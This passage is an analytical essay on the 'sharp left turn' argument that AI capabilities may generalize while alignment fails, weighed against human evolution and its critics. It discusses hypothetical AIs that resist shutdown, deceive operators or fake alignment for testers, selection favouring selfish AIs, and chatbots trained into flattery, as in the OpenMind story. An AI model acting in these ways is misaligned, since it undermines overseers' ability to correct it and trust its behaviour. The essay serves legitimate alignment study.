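# Human evolution as an analogy for sudden jumps in AI capability: the sharp-left-turn argument and its critics

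## Natural selection, AI training and the terms of the argument

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical stage in the development of artificial intelligence at which a system's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its alignment (the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend) fails to carry over. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the scenario in mid-2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a closely related argument shortly before in *AGI ruin* (2022). Both argue by analogy with human evolution. In their account, humans came to dominate the planet too quickly for much biological change, and they did so without adopting the goal of spreading their genes, though natural selection had shaped them to do exactly that. If AI training resembles natural selection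 closely enough, good behaviour in today's systems may be poor evidence of how future systems will behave. Critics reject the resemblance, the account of human evolution, or both.

### Selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs when organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their design, designs vary, and some designs reproduce faster than others because of their differences. Over many generations, the faster-reproducing variant usually becomes standard in the species. *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), by Tooby and Cosmides, gives roughly these conditions as the logical core of Darwin's theory. Tooby and Cosmides were founders of evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a set of evolved mechanisms.

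Counting an animal's own young misses part of this. A gene that inclines an animal to help its sister can spread even if the helper has fewer young as a result, because the sister may well carry the same gene. Biologists therefore speak of inclusive genetic fitness: an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when helping pays. A gene for helping spreads if

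$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that a gene in one of them is also in the other because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more. Full siblings have *r* = 1/2, so *rb* is 1.5. This is greater than *c*, which is 1, so a gene for helping spreads. If the bird helped a half-sister instead (*r* = 1/4), *rb* would be 0.75 and the gene would become rarer. If it helped a first cousin (*r* = 1/8), the cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks for the gene to spread.

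The AI debate mostly uses a simplified version of natural selection, in which selection optimizes organisms for inclusive fitness. Tooby and Cosmides point out that fitness is the expected result of an inherited design, so counting one individual's children does not measure it. In sexual species, selection can also favor conflicting effects in different sets of genes within the same body.

### Why evolved creatures have drives

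A bird has an urge to feed whatever begs near the nest, and it acts on that urge without multiplying *r* (relatedness) by *b* (the benefit to the recipient). The urge exists because ancestors with it left more copies of their genes than rivals without it.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that "organisms try to maximize their fitness" does not follow from "evolution maximizes fitness", and they think much of the biology of their day had made that inference. They point out that an organism's genes are fixed at conception, and that past conditions determined which genes those are. The organism can therefore only run the mechanisms it inherited, and these serve its fitness to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways those mechanisms depend on.

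Tooby and Cosmides's main example is incest avoidance. Inbreeding harms offspring, and among our foraging ancestors, children who grew up in close contact were usually close kin. The evolved mechanism appears to dampen sexual interest between people who spent their first years together. Unrelated boys and girls who grew up in small, intimate groups in Israeli kibbutzim later had little sexual interest in one another. A biologist who assumes that people maximize fitness has to look for a hidden reproductive benefit in this, and with enough ingenuity can always find one. Tooby and Cosmides can explain it without such a benefit, because growing up together triggered the mechanism even though the children were unrelated.

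Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title phrase from the same two authors and applies it to food. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most valuable calories. People still have the same taste buds, but a scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Someone deliberately trying to maximize their genetic fitness would not eat the ice cream unless they were starving.

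*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why natural selection did not produce creatures that calculate how to spread their genes. The first is that the calculation would take too much computation. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a dislike of pain leads to the same behavior with almost no computation. The second is that early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA existed, so the whole concept of fitness would have had to be inborn, while hunger and pain relate to things the senses already detect.

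Some biologists at the time did not accept this view. Tooby and Cosmides, arguing against them, quote the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's suggestion that a single deep rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring one rears to maturity, might underlie varied social behaviour. They allow that this can be a useful way to build models, as long as it is not taken to describe what goes on inside the animal. How well human drives still serve fitness today is a separate, empirical question.

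### How AI training works

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. The network receives an input and produces an output, and a function called the loss measures the output's error as a single number. In gradient descent, the training program uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then moves each one a little in that direction.

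A network that multiplies its input by a single parameter, *w*, can illustrate a training step. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* is currently 2. The output is then 4, and the squared-error loss is (4 − 6)² = 4. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, which is negative, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises to 2.4, the output rises to 4.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word or word fragment, but training uses the same kind of step.

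Reinforcement learning can train a system even when there is no right answer to compare its output against. The system acts and receives a score called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Chatbot developers commonly train a model to predict text first, then use reinforcement learning.

Loss and reward measure how good a network's output is, but they do not directly set the internal processes that produce it.

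### Outer and inner objectives

Hubinger and colleagues base their terms on the difference between what a system is optimized *to do* and what, if anything, it optimizes *for*. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A trained network may be like the cap, or it may run a search of its own, comparing possible plans by some standard and picking the best. In that case there are two optimizers: the training process, which they call the base optimizer, and the network it produces, which they call a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below").

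Each has its own criterion. The *outer objective* is the criterion by which an optimizing process selects or adjusts what it builds: fitness for natural selection, loss or reward for AI training. The *inner objective* is what the resulting mind itself pursues. Hubinger and colleagues say "base objective" and "mesa-objective", and write the relation between them like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

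The symbol θ stands for the parameters and π for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. On the right, the network adopts the policy that does best by its own objective. On the left, training picks the parameters whose policy does best by the outer objective. The inner objective does not appear in the left-hand expression, so it affects the result of training only through the behaviour it produces. The outer objective therefore cannot distinguish between two inner objectives that produce the same behaviour throughout training. The formula assumes that the network optimizes perfectly, which no real network does, but the point about behaviour holds without that assumption.

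The two objectives can differ when the inner one is a *proxy*, something that accompanied the outer objective during selection or training and became wanted for its own sake, as sweetness accompanied nutrition. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose inner objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans well. In somebody's house, it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil instead.

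*Distribution shift*, a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those it meets later, exposes the proxy. The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Reaching the door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may walk skilfully to a red object. It has kept its skill at mazes but uses it to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers now call goal misgeneralization.

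Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the *inner alignment* problem, the gap between the outer and inner objectives, from the *outer alignment* problem, the gap between the outer objective and what the developers wanted. Natural selection had no developers and no intentions, so the human case bears only on the inner problem. Hubinger and colleagues also leave open when a trained network will have an inner objective at all, so anyone who doubts that AI systems have one can reject the argument at that step.

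### The standard mapping

With these terms the analogy fits in a table. The right-hand column gives one objection to each row.

| In human evolution | In AI development | One objection |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training by gradient descent | Selection alters genomes, from which brains grow and then learn; gradient descent alters the network itself |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | Loss or reward | Fitness is one sparse measure, while developers can grade outputs in detail |
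| Ancestral environment | Training data and tasks | Nobody arranged the ancestral environment, while developers choose the data |
| Modern world | Deployment | An observer might have foreseen modern tastes from the ancestral drives |

Critics dispute every row. Several of their objections appear in Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI. On fitness, the optimist notes that we say a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, even though fitness is just whatever gets selected. By the same standard, the optimist argues, humans were optimized to mate, hunt, gather, make allies and avoid disease. People still care about these things, so the match between outer and inner objective looks far better. The pessimist answers that humans remain the only known case of an outer optimizer producing a general intelligence, and that the differences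 are real but do not change the lesson. The table does not settle which of them is right, because that depends on whether the features that differ between evolution and AI training are the ones that produced the human outcome.

### What the analogy is supposed to show

People use the analogy to support two claims that are easily confused. The first is that AI abilities can jump, as human abilities did. The second is that optimizing for an outer objective can produce a mind that does not pursue it, and that the mismatch may show only in new situations. The *Sharp Left Turn* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, combines the two claims in a single sentence. In a follow-up to his original post, Soares lists the capability jump and the failure of alignment to generalize as separate facts, and adds that the jump is likely to break alignment properties that held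 before.

The two claims are worth separating because either could be true without the other. If abilities jump and goals carry over, the system suddenly becomes more capable but still behaves well. If goals drift while abilities climb slowly, developers have a chance to notice the drift in weaker systems and correct it. The warning about tests therefore depends on both claims. Stone tools and population history are evidence about the jump in abilities, while contraception and birth rates are evidence about whether goals carry over.

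Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a third, separate argument from Darwin. He holds that natural selection will act literally on populations of AIs, rather than serving as an analogy for training, as companies copy the systems that compete well and drop the rest. According to Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, his argument rests on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, the variants differ in survival and reproduction, and the differences are heritable. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, so selection will favour selfish systems. Cooperation among animals does not reassure him. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) argues that reciprocity gives an advanced AI no reason to help humans, since it would gain nothing from the exchange. Kin selection works only between genetic relatives, and the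 relatedness term *r* in Hamilton's rule is zero between a person and a program.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that breeding meets them too. When people with foresight do the selecting, they can favour docility, as they did in dogs. That seems right, though breeding can also have unexpected results. Davis's pessimist mentions an attempt to select the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, which produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. A sharp left turn does not require this, because it could happen inside a single system that never had a rival or a copy.

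### Where the argument came from

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether AI would advance in one sudden, local burst. Yudkowsky cited the step from apes to humans, in which modest changes to the brain brought enormous power. Hanson answered from economic history, in which growth has sped up several times while the gains spread widely. Their debate was mostly about abilities, and the 2019 paper, written with MIRI's support, added terms for discussing goals. In it, Hubinger and colleagues dropped an older term, "optimization daemons", partly because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic overtones. They kept evolution as an illustration, but in a footnote they call it an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and warn that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The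 posts of mid-2022 relied on the analogy much more heavily. *AGI Ruin*, which appeared on 5 June, treats human evolution as the only data point in which an outer optimizer actually produced general intelligence, and tells readers to be wary of anyone who ignores it. Soares's post followed and made human evolution the central analogy for a jump in abilities that alignment does not keep up with.

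## The case from human history for a sharp left turn

Humans landed on the Moon even though natural selection never selected our ancestors for rocket engineering. Soares expects a similar pattern in AI. He guesses that a team will at some point train a system whose abilities reach so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that it will then threaten the entire world more or less on its own. He thinks the things it does best will probably be things no one trained it to do, and he expects its alignment to fail at the same stage.

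Neither he nor Yudkowsky sets the argument out as a formal proof. Put in order, their premises run roughly like this:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness and for nothing else.
2. The abilities it produced later worked in fields that had played no part in selection, and they changed the world abruptly.
3. When people became able to understand fitness, they did not take it up as their goal. They kept the drives they already had.
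4. These outcomes had a general cause. Many different tasks push a mind towards good reasoning, and nothing pushes it equally hard towards one particular goal.
5. Gradient descent resembles natural selection closely enough for the same cause to operate in AI training.
6. At some stage, therefore, an AI's abilities will spread far beyond its training and its alignment will not.
7. Good behaviour before that stage is weak evidence about behaviour after it.

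The history covers only one species, so it supports a prediction about AI only if the fourth and fifth premises hold. Most of the reasoning in the 2022 posts is about the fourth premise.

### Flight and contraception

People often tell Soares that no single AI could surpass everyone else, because a state or other large organization would already have a slightly weaker system to keep it in check. He replies that the intelligent species natural selection produced broke sharply from earlier trends in what animals could do. Using machines, humans fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry more cargo.

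He then lists the answers he usually hears: that natural selection wasn't optimizing very intelligently, that humans may not have been far above the evolutionary trend, or that the human advantage may simply have been the invention of culture, in which case an AI that arrives in a world already full of culture can't gain the same advantage again. He answers none of these in the post, and says he is summarizing his position instead of arguing for it. So the post's case for an abrupt human rise rests on three measures of transport. These measures capture late developments, since humans had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before the first balloon flight.

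He also discusses goals. An ape has to rely on its drives because it cannot do the abstract reasoning that connects eating to fitness. Humans could in principle work out how much food, and which partners, would best spread their genes, and then act on the answer. Instead they invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food and have them calculate fitness.

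In a footnote, Soares adds a comparison that I think supports his case better than the condom example. Clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to have their goals "corrected". They have no interest in replacing their liking for good meals with explicit fitness maximization, even if someone could rewire their brains to make the calculation effortless.

Human motivation did not have to change for any of this to happen, since people who use contraception have much the same drives as people who lived before it existed. Fitness was never their goal, and new options only made that visible, which is why Soares writes that the capability jump *reveals* alignment to be shallow. Some critics think modern people still serve fitness on the whole.

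### The attractor well

Soares explains this with the "attractor well", an idea from the study of dynamics. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the same low point, and Soares thinks good reasoning is like that point. In his view, very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies them. That is also how natural selection, with no understanding or foresight, could produce general intelligence. Soares thinks humans are only a little way down the well.

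The well has a free parameter, which is whatever the mind is trying to achieve. Standard decision theory gives a compact way to write the point, though Soares does not use it. An ideal reasoner picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is its estimate of how likely outcome *o* is if it takes action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is how much it wants that outcome. Better estimates, and a more thorough search through the possible actions, help it whatever *U* happens to be. Training on many tasks can therefore improve both of these without settling *U*. The formula idealizes a good deal. A real network may have no separate component that corresponds to *U*, and someone who thinks that skills and motives come tangled together in a trained network will not accept that one can slide into place while the other stays loose.

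Soares goes further and argues that the slide will damage existing good behaviour. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once somebody switches it off. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Training a system to accept shutdown therefore means training it to make an exception to reasoning that works everywhere else. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* compares this to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer throughout training, but it probably won't when it meets new kinds of problems, if its arithmetic is good enough to handle them. Yudkowsky adds that MIRI researchers looked for, but did not find, a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off but does not seek it.

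Human evolution provides little evidence for the prediction that an AI will resist its trained limits. Natural selection never trained people to accept being switched off, so there was no such restraint for their intelligence to weaken. The prediction rests on reasoning about goals in general, which does not depend on human history.

In a follow-up post, Soares replies to several objectors, though he wrote both sides of most of the exchanges and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the objectors. His version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar argues that every step of gradient descent teaches an AI a little about how to get things done and a little about what its trainers value. With a good enough measure of value, the trainers could keep going until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all the gains in ability come from the training. A huge share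 of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks, which natural selection did not shape, and he expects an AI's abilities to snowball in a similar way without making it more aligned.

This reply makes the argument depend on where the abilities come from. If an AI gains most of its ability during training, Hebbar is right that each gain comes with some correction of its goals. Soares's argument works only if a large share of the gain comes from something else. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope attributes the rapid growth of human abilities to a flaw peculiar to evolution, in which nearly everything a brain had learned was lost when its owner died.

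Another objector suggests that the target for alignment may be wide. An AI does not need a subtle grasp of ethics to see that people would object to its killing everyone, so deference and caution may have an attractor of their own. Soares grants that some goals are easier to specify than others, but says this does not establish which goals a system will pursue after its abilities increase sharply.

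### Why the world corrects beliefs and not goals

Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion by arguing that feedback corrects a mind's beliefs but not its goals. When a mind has a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and when it has a bad method for forming beliefs, the errors pile up until training fixes the method.

Suppose a company trains an AI to dispatch delivery vans. If the system believes a closed bridge is open, the vans arrive late, its score drops, and gradient descent alters whatever produced the belief. Suppose also that, in every training case, drivers mark a parcel as delivered exactly when they deliver it. A system whose goal is to get parcels to people will behave just like one whose goal is to get the marks. Both receive the same score, so training doesn't favor either goal.

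A false belief also survives training if no training case exposes it, so feedback during training can't by itself explain why abilities would carry over to new situations so much better than goals. Yudkowsky adds the premise that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work at all. He holds that this structure suits any orderly environment, which is why humans could walk on the Moon. He sees no equally simple core for alignment, and certainly none that gradient descent would find more easily than natural selection could have found "want inclusive fitness".

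A mind with such a core can also keep correcting its beliefs after training ends. If the dispatcher moves to a city it has never seen, it will discover its mistakes about the streets when vans arrive late. But nothing that happens there will show it that it should have wanted the parcels rather than the marks. If somebody tells it so, it will learn what people want, but it can know that without wanting the same thing. This seems to me the strongest part of the case. It doesn't depend on the human story being abrupt, but it does depend on the simple core, which Yudkowsky asserts more than he demonstrates.

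In Yudkowsky's account, humans went through a takeoff of about 50,000 years, which was already very fast by the standards of natural selection. Farming began roughly 40,000 years into it, but people did not stop acting in ways that served their genetic fitness then. They stopped later, in one quick burst, when they had far more technology than their ancestors (including contraception), reflected on themselves much more, and took more of their programming, as he puts it, from culture. Many assumptions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in an AI's abilities to have a similar effect, so its developers would face many new problems more or less at once.

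If someone had checked every thousand years during that takeoff whether humans still acted in ways that spread their genes, the answer would have been yes in the first forty checks and in most of the later ones. By then the inspector would have had a long record of good results from creatures that were already smarter than any other species.

Yudkowsky's dates are in some tension with Soares's claim that alignment fails "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward. If the dates are right, human ability had been growing for tens of thousands of years before behaviour stopped serving the ends evolution had selected for. A record of good behaviour would then offer little reassurance, though someone able to look inside the system might have found the drives at any point, because they were there the whole time. In *The Standard Analogy*, Davis's optimist says that aliens who watched early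 humans could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. His pessimist retorts that sane aliens would have, and that they could also predict what today's chatbots will turn out to care about, which would be things we have no words for.

Soares also imagines an observer who takes brain scans of mammals throughout their evolution. The observer sees hunger instincts in the scans but isn't worried, because no animal is yet clever enough to represent fitness, and plans to fix the motives when one is. Meanwhile, the observer gets quite good at decoding the visual cortex. Then a primate invents language and abstract thought. Tools that could decode what an animal was seeing can't decode the primate's reasoning about topology, so the observer loses the ability to read the mind just when doing so begins to matter.

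### The OpenMind story

Soares illustrates what he expects with a fictional developer called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulations and finds that they readily pursue objectives described in English. OpenMind wants a system that people can switch off, so it designates some game characters as operators and trains the system to let them remove it from play. To limit collateral damage, it trains the system not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains the system on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and the system learns the right answers as easily as it learns anything else. The staff conclude that alignment was easy and that they must have been lucky.

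After the system takes its sharp left turn, only some of its training still holds. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that lesson carries over well. But the shutdown training fails, and the system starts wanting to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception helps.

The company trained the system to avoid wishful thinking and to accept shutdown, and as far as anyone could tell, both lessons had worked. Wishful thinking makes a mind worse at almost any task, so the system's other learning keeps reinforcing the first lesson. It doesn't reinforce the second, because accepting shutdown doesn't help with any of those tasks.

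Yudkowsky gives a rough argument for why tests may not warn developers about many alignment problems. One of these problems is that an AI may change its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If we know nothing about when this problem first arises compared with the others, we might guess that it falls in the middle, though he acknowledges that this is only a guess. About half of the alignment problems of a superintelligence would then first appear after the system had begun to deceive its testers. Developers could try to bring on the later problems early, under safe conditions, but they would have to foresee them all, produce them in the right form, and find fixes that still worked on the real problems.

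OpenMind is a story, so it is evidence only of what Soares believes, but it makes that belief specific. He predicts that lessons in accurate thinking will survive a jump in ability and lessons in restraint will not, even when the same people taught both and both passed the same sort of test.

### What would count against it

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point at which an AI's intelligence becomes general enough to be dangerous, as human intelligence is and chimpanzee intelligence is not. He says this could happen through recursive self-improvement, a process familiar from older arguments about AI risk, in which an AI rewrites itself to be more intelligent and then uses the added intelligence to rewrite itself again. But he does not mean that process in particular. Humans left the other animals far behind without the understanding or control needed to redesign their own minds.

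He also says in advance that some findings will not reassure him, such as language models handling moral dilemmas as well as they handle other questions. He points out that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues. If somebody enhanced both species until they understood genetic fitness, he argues, this difference would be no reason to expect the chimpanzees to be readier to give up hunger and eat for the sake of their genes. He expects AI systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, and expects this to create a false sense of security.

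Soares raises an obvious objection to his own view, which is that no evidence could ever count against it. He replies that he is stating in advance which results his theory predicts, so that nobody can later present them as a surprise, and that he isn't declaring he will ignore evidence. But he concedes it is awkward that people have already seen most of the advance warning he expects, so those who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

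A little probability makes it clearer how much he can claim. An observation changes the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the pessimistic theory gave a 90% chance that chatbots would become good at moral questions and the optimistic theory gave 99%. The ratio is about 0.91, so someone who began at even odds would then give the pessimistic theory about a 48% chance. Soares is right that this is not much evidence, but ten independent observations of this strength would lower the chance from 50% to about 28%. To resist that conclusion, he has to say that the observations are not independent, because they all concern systems from before the sharp left turn. That reply is fair if there is a turn, but whether there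 is one is the point in dispute.

He names two things that could change his mind. One is a technical understanding of intelligence, which might undermine his model. The other is AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say what the thresholds are and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that had taken no such turn would also convince him, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. His view is therefore falsifiable in principle, but without stated thresholds, nobody else can tell whether AI has already passed one.

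### Three claims, and which of them humans bear on

Soares's scenario combines several claims. A few weeks later, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separated it into three main claims and two optional ones that would make the danger worse. Victoria Krakovna, cited here as Vika, and her co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. The right-hand column below assesses how far the human case could support each claim, even granting Soares's account of the history.

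| Claim about AI | What the human case could contribute |
|---|---|
| Abilities will work in many domains that training never targeted | Support: the species that evolved as foragers also built rockets |
| Optional: abilities in different domains will all spread at the same time | Not much: people were farming thousands of years before they reached space |
| Optional: abilities will spread in a sudden transition and not continuously | It depends on how abrupt the human rise was, and by what measure |
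| Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition | Partial support: behaviour that had served fitness stopped serving it, but nobody was applying a technique |
| Humans will be unable to prevent the transition or to align the system in time | Nothing: natural selection had no supervisor who could have noticed and stepped in |

I would stress the bottom row, because nothing in human evolution corresponds to a developer who reads the results, gets worried and changes the training. Soares acknowledges that people can foresee these difficulties and adjust, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had. He thinks current proposals still fall short, but he bases this on the proposals themselves rather than on human prehistory.

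Vika and colleagues also suggest how abilities could spread so far. Most of their mechanisms involve thinking or learning outside the training process, much as human culture developed outside the genes. An AI might write documents to itself and build up knowledge from them, or its training might find a general method of learning that replaces many narrow tricks. They suggest that a bottleneck could make the transition sudden. Many skills could improve smoothly for years while one missing skill limits their use, and when it arrives, the others all become more effective together. Their example is an AI that comes to understand its own situation, including how its training and deployment work, and can then plan with that knowledge.

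One of the group later added that the sharp left turn is a special case of a wider worry about AI. The wider worry still depends on the claims that abilities will spread far and that people will fail to intervene, but it doesn't require the spread to be sudden or simultaneous, and it requires only some weaker form of the claim that alignment techniques stop working. A reader can therefore reject the evolutionary argument for a jump without rejecting the wider worry.

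### Squirrels, taste buds and the book of 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers with a long online supplement. The supplement to its fourth chapter, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, restates the half of the argument that concerns goals, starting with the example of squirrels. A squirrel hoards nuts out of an urge and may not even know that hoarding leads to having food in winter. (The few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide.) A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes, and stored nuts as part of a plan, would need a brain that understood how winter, food and mating connect. Its ancestors had to survive many winters before such a brain existed, so they needed the instinct first.

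The same order of events explains the taste for sugar. A direct desire for nutrition would have needed genes for the concept of health and for knowledge of which flavours go with healthy food. Connecting sweetness to an existing reward system was far easier. Flavour was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for fitness, so Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires "proxies of proxies". They add that love and friendship are no less precious for having started this way.

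The 2022 version said that apes could not yet reason about fitness. The book generalises this, arguing that training selects whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time, and that early in training this will be a shallow drive. In an example from current AI, developers often reinforced chatbots for flattering people. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chatbots acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter, which goes badly wrong when a user is close to psychosis. They add that the training data did not clearly separate "do what is helpful" from "do what makes the person say it was helpful".

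In her September 2025 review *More Was Possible*, Collier thinks that examples like this one count against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares predict strange, alien motives, but flattery is easy to understand because it keeps people using the product and so earns money. She also points out that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and that developers have become reasonably good at suppressing the open hostility that an early Microsoft chatbot was notorious for. I think she is right that flattery isn't alien. But it is still a proxy that stood in for helpfulness during training and later diverged from it, which is enough for the squirrel argument. Predicting goals that no human would recognize requires further support, though.

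In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that empathy began as a shortcut. Early primates needed to predict one another, and because their brains were much alike, each could use its own as a model. The separation between model and self was imperfect, so we wince when a rock lands on somebody else's toe. This account is speculative, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the real one is probably more complicated. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain and has to learn about people from scratch, so it would not develop kindness in this way. They also write that culture shaped human values, and that Christian universalism played a role in ending slavery. People still differ a great deal in what they value, which suggests that an engineer would have trouble getting the same result reliably.

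The book contains much less on sudden jumps. According to Collier, the idea that AI will pass quickly from subhuman to superhuman gets two sentences in the introduction and no real defence, although the fictional takeover in the middle chapters depends on it. The supplement discusses the question more cautiously than Soares did in 2022. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably". They accept that progress can look smooth, and mention the steady exponential growth that the research organization METR has measured in the length of tasks AIs can complete. But they argue that a smooth change in one quantity can still have abrupt results, as in nuclear fission.

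A nuclear chain reaction illustrates what they mean. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones in the next round, a reaction that begins with 1,000 neutrons will have died out after 1,000 rounds. If the average is 1.01, about 2% higher, the same start yields about 21 million neutrons. Someone who watched only the average as it slowly rose would see nothing special happen at 1.

*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* applies this to primates. A chimpanzee's brain is very similar to a human's but about a quarter of the size, and the human brain has no extra module for being very clever. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that primate brains crossed a critical threshold that an observer could not have located by examining brains. On whether AI has similar thresholds, they write "Who knows!" Soares was more certain in 2022, when he expected the sharp left turn and called the failure of alignment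 predictable. They also say more about the possibility that AIs might automate AI research and so get out of control, which his 2022 post had treated as optional.

How much the change matters depends on whether the argument needs a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky told Collier, in response to an earlier version of her review, that he does not think his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees, because the book's warning that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" makes sense to her only if the AIs we can study now are so unlike the dangerous ones that we can learn nothing from them. She thinks gradual progress would make that hard to believe. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal, treats this as one of the two criticisms in her review that most need an answer.

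Yudkowsky argues that there will be a single decisive test even if progress is slow. An AI may gain power over many years, but there will still be a first time when it could overpower its makers and knows that it could. *AGI Ruin* had already made this point in 2022, and added that rehearsals with weaker systems would produce local patches that break later. But slow progress would give developers a long series of systems to study beforehand, each only slightly weaker than the next, and I find it hard to believe that they would learn as little from them as Yudkowsky expects.

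## The case that the human jump had causes AI training lacks

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, agrees with Soares that most modern human ability came from outside the genes. But he thinks that this ability grew so quickly because natural selection had been wasting almost everything that brains learn, and that AI developers have no comparable waste to fix. Pope published this argument in April 2023, and it won a first prize that year in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

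### Learning that died with its owner

Pope treats evolution as a two-level optimization, in which natural selection is a slow outer process that shapes a faster inner one, within-lifetime learning. An octopus may spend a year finding out which dens are safe and how to open a clam, but it dies at about the time its eggs hatch, and its young start again with only what the genes carry. Such learning affects the next generation only by helping some octopuses leave more young than others.

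Humans go through the same cycle, except that they teach the next generation part of what they have learned. Children then learn from better material than their parents had, add to it, and pass on the larger stock, a process called cumulative culture. In machine-learning terms, each generation improves the training data for the next.

Pope thinks our ancestors' brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, but with little visible effect while each person's knowledge was lost at death. Once culture began to preserve some of that knowledge, it accumulated across generations, so human capability could jump without any sudden change in the brain. People in this debate call such unused capacity an "overhang".

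### The arithmetic

Pope estimates the size of the reserve with a short calculation. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, an update being one small change in response to experience, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates}$$

Pope puts the number of learning updates in 20 years at about 1.2 billion. Natural selection makes one update in that time, as differences in reproductive success change how common each gene is. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes part of lasting culture, culture still gets about 126,000 updates for each update by natural selection. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

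The calculation has four inputs, one of which is easy to miss:

$$R = u \times T \times f \times v$$

Here *R* is the speed of culture relative to genes, *u* is the number of brain updates per second, *T* is the length of a generation in seconds, *f* is the share of learning that culture keeps, and *v* is the value of one brain update relative to one generation of selection. Pope calculated his figure with *v* = 1, but he thinks *v* is probably higher, because the brain is probably the better optimizer.

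Only the length of a generation is known with any accuracy. The others are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each of them:

| Change to the inputs | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|
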